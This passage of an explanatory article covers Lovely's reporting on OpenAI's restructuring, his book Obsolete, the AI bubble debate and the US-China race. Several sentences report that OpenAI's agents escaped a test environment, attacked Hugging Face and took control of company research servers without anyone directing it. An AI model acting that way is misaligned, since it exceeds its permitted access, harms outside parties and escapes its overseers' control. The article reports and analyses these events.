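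Lovely scored the third prediction false because the nonprofit received $130 billion rather than tens of billions. He blamed the jump in OpenAI's valuation. At the spring valuation of $300 billion, 26 percent of OpenAI would have been worth $78 billion, which supports his explanation. The score is strict, since he correctly expected a large payment for the caps and got only the amount wrong.

The fourth prediction has not come true yet. The nonprofit promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical work to make society resilient to AI, after an earlier $50 million for nonprofits and community groups. Neither is mainly a plan to buy OpenAI's services. But OpenAI gave no timetable for the $25 billion, and the campaigners worried that some of it could still benefit the company, for example by paying to teach people to use ChatGPT.

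### Did the nonprofit era end?

In an October headline, Lovely announced the end of OpenAI's nonprofit era. A week later, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer and one of the April letter's main authors, discussed the same deal in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode titled "OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die".

Lovely focused on the profit caps and the board's control of every business decision, both of which the nonprofit lost. Whitmer gave weight to what survived, including the committee that can stop a release, the right to choose the company's directors and the attorneys general's continuing oversight. He was also comparing the outcome with the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with almost no power. He called the outcome "just a bad deal" compared with what OpenAI should have been.

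Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compared the old structure, the original plan and the outcome. Whitmer helped write it, so its similar verdict doesn't independently support his. The table below lists its main findings.

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
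| Nonprofit's control | Full management control | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors, can remove them, and can block safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's full control | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and 20 conditions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once built | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, with no profits above the caps | 26% ($130 billion), plus the warrant |

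Lovely's headline is therefore right about profits and most business decisions, including lobbying, where directors may now weigh shareholders' interests, but wrong about safety, where the nonprofit still formally has the final say. Lovely was more careful in the article itself, where he called the new protections "modest but meaningful". Whitmer regretted that the nonprofit would no longer govern AGI, which the company can now sell like any other product.

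The remaining powers depend heavily on who uses them. When the deal closed, the same people sat on both boards except for Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. Three of the committee's four members were also directors of the company whose products they might have to stop. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Lovely that the overlap mattered somewhat less because the nonprofit's directors still have a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce.

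### Since the settlement

Lovely had called Musk's lawsuit the "last real unknown". Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk wanted the court to dismantle the for-profit company and remove Altman and Greg Brockman, and that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The restructuring survived, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, which was the central legal question of Lovely's coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal.

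The trial also produced the best public evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. OpenAI has not said when or why the committee made these requests, so it is hard to tell whether the settlement made any difference.

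The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation, but the public doesn't know whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs. In a September review, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. With less than two months left before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second nonprofit-only director, and its two newest directors had joined both boards. The nonprofit's stake had grown to nearly $200 billion.

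On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company over the attack, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which Bonta could have used without the 2025 agreement. The suit still suggests that the agreement is working poorly. OpenAI had promised to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations", but he accuses it of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

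## What do the newsletter and the book argue, and how have critics answered?

OR Books published *Obsolete* with The Nation on 29 September 2026, after postponing it from June and then from mid-September. The subtitle changed again before publication, and the race to "Replace You" became a race to "Replace Us".

Lovely argues that AI companies are openly trying to replace human labour, that they may succeed, and that only political action will reliably stop them. OR Books describes the book as an answer to readers who don't know about the effort, don't believe it will work, or think nobody can stop it.

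### From the Jacobin cover story to "AI reform"

Much of the argument goes back to *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely's 2024 cover story for Jacobin, based on five months of research and about three dozen interviews. It opens with powerful people who seem relaxed about machines taking humanity's place. Google's co-founder Larry Page called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution", and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, said that "we should not resist succession".

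The article described a three-sided debate. Boosters wanted to build powerful AI quickly, safety advocates feared it could kill everyone, and critics of AI's present harms thought talk of extinction distracted from those harms. Lovely argued that the feud between the last two groups hid a more important division, between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human. An obedient AGI would be an employer's ideal worker, because it would need no wages or breaks and would never join a union.

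In a This Is Hell! radio interview about the article *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely predicted that AGI would mean fewer jobs but more production, and said that who gets the surplus is a political question. He warned that only OpenAI's word guaranteed the public a share of profits above the caps, which the company has since removed.

The book calls the three sides accelerationists, worriers and critics. The critics are now mainly people who doubt that AGI is possible, such as the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote a paper dismissing language models as "stochastic parrots". Lovely counts himself among a fourth group, the AI reformers, who take AI's potential seriously and see democratic governance, not technical fixes alone, as the main remedy. He combines the worriers' concerns with the critics' because he thinks present harms and possible catastrophes are "symptoms of the same underlying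 dynamics", namely competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. The London critic Christopher Webb quotes this reasoning in *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), his review of the book for Jacobin. Lovely's examples of present harms include chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves.

This is a good account of why companies take both kinds of risk, but problems with a common cause can still need different remedies. Age limits and lawsuits might make chatbots safer for teenagers without slowing the development of AGI. In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, Lovely also told Current Affairs that the deeper cause was competition in general, between countries as well as companies. If so, putting AI under public control would not remove the danger by itself, because governments also compete with each other.

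### How the book makes its case

Lovely starts with OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about paid work. He thinks people should picture a new kind of machine that "produces labor itself" rather than a new kind of mind. He calls the attempt to build it the Obsoleting Project. Looms and tractors let owners replace some workers, but every business still depended on people, who take years to raise and educate. A machine that could do any job would end that dependence. Lovely calls the project "an inequality engine" because anyone with enough capital could buy as much labour as they liked, and people who live by their work would have little left to bargain with.

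*The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), an extract from the book published in Jacobin, traces this ambition to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers. Babbage wanted to divide work into small, measurable tasks, partly to curb what he called the "idleness" and "dishonesty" of workers. Lovely compares this with Amazon, where workers say that software tracks their every move. He also cites a World Economic Forum survey in which more than 40 percent of large employers planned to cut staff by 2030 because of automation. The survey supports his claim about what employers want, but the Forum's press release, which he links to, led with 78 million new jobs by 2030.

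Whether the companies can succeed is harder to establish. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Amodei sells the technology, so a Stanford study of payroll data is better evidence. It found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent in just over a year. That drop is large, but it covers one age group in selected occupations and can't show whether AI will eventually do most jobs.

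Lovely also points to the unprecedented amount of money going into the project. That shows what investors believe, but investors have been wrong before. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he dismisses the companies' hope that AI will design its own better successors as a story futurists have told since the 1960s. AI's mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 make it harder to believe that the technology is close to its limits, though proving theorems is still far from doing every job. Newport agrees with Lovely that the pursuit does harm whether or not it succeeds, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning care less about whom they hurt.

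In the last step, Lovely explains why he doesn't expect engineers to solve the problem. AI safety researchers usually use "alignment" to mean getting AI systems to do what people want and, in some versions, making sure that people want the right things. Lovely adds an economic layer and a geopolitical one, and calls the whole problem the "Alignment Polycrisis". He argues that unregulated companies will make their AI safe only to the extent that safety helps them compete, and that fear of foreign rivals pushes governments to cut corners.

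Lovely concludes that solving alignment is "neither necessary nor sufficient". It isn't sufficient because a perfectly obedient AI could still take everyone's job and enrich its owners. This is the book's strongest reply to researchers who treat AI risk as an engineering problem. He presumably considers alignment unnecessary because a society that never builds such an AI has no need to control it.

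### What Lovely proposes

Lovely wants to stop companies from developing machines that could replace all human labour. *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, which introduces his August 2026 TIME essay, sets two conditions for any further work on them: "strong public buy-in and a scientific consensus on safety". He bases the first condition on democracy, arguing that everyone should have a say in whether a company builds such machines because they would irreversibly change life for everyone, wherever they were built.

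The conditions would be hard to meet because scientists disagree so much about AI's dangers that a consensus could take decades. Until then, the policy would work as a ban.

Lovely doesn't want to abolish AI. He calls deep learning "incredible" but thinks the wrong people are using it for the wrong purposes, and one of the book's final chapters is titled "Actually Democratic AI". Good uses are hard to separate from bad ones because the same model can serve both. A model that helps a programmer finish a day's work in an hour may also let the employer manage with fewer programmers.

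Lovely wants a mass movement to win a ban. His model is the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s, which he credits with turning Ronald Reagan towards arms control. He is donating his royalties to Irreplaceable, a group organising against the race to replace human workers. He also sees AI companies' employees as allies. In May 2026 he reported that Google DeepMind's British staff had voted to unionise, for reasons other than pay. He argued in the headline that AI workers' power was "near its peak".

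### Is AI a bubble?

If AI is a bubble that will soon burst, nobody needs to organise against it. The best-known advocate of the bubble view is Ed Zitron, whose main argument was that companies such as OpenAI lose money even on their paying customers. In November 2025 he said that running the models, before any spending on training, cost OpenAI two or three times its revenue, which would mean that its losses grow as it gains customers.

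In June 2026 Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts. A source had leaked them to him, and he had shared them with the Financial Times to confirm that they were genuine. Lovely used the figures to argue against Zitron in the Obsolete article *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
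| Cost of revenue (mainly serving customers) | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| Administration | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

Lovely calculated that the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was 28 percent in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025. If Zitron had been right about the cost of running the models, both margins would have been far below zero.

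According to Lovely, Zitron now says that training costs should count towards the margin too. Lovely calls this "a totally different argument". He is right that Zitron had been arguing something else, but the new argument may be better. Lovely treats training as a fixed cost that OpenAI can recover by growing. But if customers leave whenever a rival has a better model, OpenAI has to keep paying to train new models just to keep its revenue. However, research and development spending fell from 2.1 to 1.5 times revenue in a year, as we would expect if Lovely is right.

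A reader objected that Lovely had ignored sales and marketing. Subtracting those costs turns OpenAI's 2025 gross profit of $5.57 billion into a loss of about $160 million. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, since some of the marketing brings in customers who will stay for years, but it makes the business look much less healthy than a 43 percent margin does. Lovely also wrote that OpenAI earns this margin while serving hundreds of millions of free users. That depends on whether the company includes the cost of serving them in its cost of revenue, which can't be determined from the totals.

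The leak disproved Zitron's central claim about OpenAI but left open whether AI is a bubble. Lovely acknowledges this, noting that OpenAI expects to lose $115 billion before it makes a profit, almost four times Uber's previous record, and that it "might not get there". Zitron's judgement has proved less accurate on the technology than on the finances. In July 2024 he wrote that generative AI was at or past its peak and could do little more than it already did.

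### Is the race with China real?

A common objection to stopping is that China would carry on. Lovely told Current Affairs that the Cold War framing of AI was "potentially the most dangerous idea of the 21st century", because it gives both governments a reason to ignore the risks.

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely wrote that he had read the commission's 793-page report and found no evidence for Helberg's claim. The few mentions of AGI were all in the sections urging the United States to build it. He compared the claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles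 than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

Lovely showed that the commission had not supported its claim, but he acknowledged that China might be rushing to build AGI after all. His own evidence about China's intentions was weaker. He relied partly on a government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, whose targets looked to him like normal industrial growth. But China published that plan in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what the government wanted in 2024.

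In a comment that Lovely appended to the post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern relayed the more recent impressions of Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk who had met Chinese investors, researchers and officials. Hsu reported that nobody there was in an arms race, because they expected to copy any American breakthrough within a few years. This account is second-hand, but Hsu had often predicted that China would overtake the West, so he had little reason to play down its ambitions. If he was right, an American halt would slow China too, since there would be less to copy.

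American companies did help promote the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2021 report by a national commission full of industry insiders and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The commission warned about China's progress and called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. By late 2024, OpenAI's Chris Lehane was warning of a "compute gap". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* takes the race seriously but puts American computing power at ten times China's. With a lead that large, the United States could adopt safety rules without falling behind. A complete stop, however, would eventually erase even a tenfold lead if China kept going.

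For that reason, Lovely's position depends on China stopping as well. In the 2024 post, he found some encouragement in Xi Jinping's recent call for more dialogue on AI, made in a meeting with Joe Biden, and in the Chinese Communist Party's emerging concern about AI safety. He advised readers to take such statements "with a grain of salt". Each side would also need a way to check that the other was keeping an agreement, which is harder for software than for missiles.

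His September 2026 Obsolete post, *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*, is about a different race, between American companies. OpenAI had reportedly trained its Astra model with a method that AI companies had until then avoided as too dangerous. The method made the model more capable but harder to understand. Lovely thought it was probably no accident that OpenAI did this after falling behind Anthropic. His only evidence is the timing, but the explanation is plausible. Congress could restrain both companies without asking China.

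### Why stop rather than slow down?

Lovely once favoured milder measures. While writing the book, he looked for proposals that wouldn't get him "written off as naive", such as building a way to pause AI development later. He came to think this was a mistake, because only stopping would avoid all the dangers he was describing, and politicians would not consider it until enough people demanded it. In a July 2026 post titled "We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence", he welcomed what he called the AI industry's biggest open letter yet but complained that it did not go far enough.

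By then the case for at least slowing down had become much stronger. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment before attacking Hugging Face that July. The company later disclosed that a group of its agents had also taken control of some of the company's research servers. OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Guardian published Lovely's article "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down" on 10 September, the day after the Axios report.

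Better safety methods could remove Pachocki's worry about speed, but not Lovely's objection that even a slower race to replace human workers would end in their replacement and lack the public's consent. In his TIME essay, Lovely called the Hugging Face attack the most powerful illustration so far of what AI safety researchers had been warning about, but he also wrote that nobody should have needed a warning. He noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how the company had instructed the models.

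Stopping would mean giving up whatever good AGI might have done. The investor Marc Andreessen argues that every delay leads to deaths that AI-driven medicine could have prevented. Webb doubts this, and Lovely would allow AI built for narrower purposes. But the recent breakthroughs in mathematics came from the kind of general-purpose model he wants companies to stop developing, so a ban might well delay some cures.

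His historical example also supports him less than he suggests. The Nuclear Freeze movement helped bring about arms-control talks and later treaties, but the superpowers never agreed to the freeze it demanded. This is a good reason to think protest can change policy on a dangerous technology, but it is closer to a precedent for slowing a technology down than for stopping it. The AI industry also helped defeat SB 1047, which would have required far less than a halt to AI development.

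### Reviews and a rival view

Early reviewers were mostly favourable. OR Books quotes Publishers Weekly as calling the book "a disquieting debut" with enough evidence to make even AI enthusiasts "want to burn their electronics". The review described the book as a warning about AI "without oversight", a milder message than Lovely's. Vox published an interview with Lovely under the headline "The people who fear AI are wasting time fighting each other". The interviewer, Marina Bolotnikova, praised Lovely for rising above the "warring tribes" of the AI debate.

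Webb's review in Jacobin is more detailed. (Some stored copies carry Lovely's name, but Jacobin lists the review under Webb's.) Webb thinks Lovely refutes most of the other camps' arguments "very successfully". He acknowledges that the claim that a tiny group is trying to make humanity obsolete may sound tendentious, even paranoid, but answers that the companies have been remarkably open about it. He also notes that Lovely treats work as a problem of political economy, while other recent books follow the workers themselves. Jacobin is a friendly venue for Lovely, since it published his original cover story and later an extract from the book.

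Other parts of the left were harder to persuade. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes several left-wing magazines that dismiss the technology's abilities. One is The Nation, the book's co-publisher, which had compared AI's knowledge to a calculator's. Lovely says he wrote partly for such sceptics. He has also found readers on the right, including Gregory Conti, an editor at large of Compact, who recommended the book there in July.

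The sharpest criticism came before the book was published, in an essay from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning think tank at Stanford. The essay calls Lovely a "prophet" on one side of what it considers a misleading choice between machines and humans, with Amodei on the other. It argues that AI is already widely used and that its effects will depend on the uses people design: "We are still driving the story." The essay mentions the book only in passing, and its criticism doesn't fit Lovely's view. He also believes that people can decide what happens, which is why he wants them to organise. He differs from the essay in thinking that a few companies are making that decision for everyone else.

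In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, the technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026) offers a left-wing alternative. He was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who had warned of human extinction, rather than to Lovely. Merchant argues that AI will not exterminate anyone of its own accord, and that the danger comes from companies that use it for surveillance, for choosing military targets and for replacing workers. He also accuses the industry of "doom marketing", or advertising a product's power by calling it a threat to humanity.

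Lovely had considered the marketing theory in his Current Affairs interview two years earlier. He saw "some truth" in it but pointed out that Sam Altman talked less about extinction as OpenAI became more powerful and closer to making a profit. If such talk were a marketing tactic, it should have become more useful during that time. Coxon's resignation is also hard to explain as marketing.

Merchant's stronger point is that AI systems do harm because people have "programmed, calibrated, and directed them". People built and deployed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI is responsible for them. But nobody directed the attack, so a company can lose control of its AI without anyone intending harm. That is far from proving that AI could cause human extinction. Merchant thinks the public can stop the companies, and that even a mistaken fear of extinction may help the movement against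 them.
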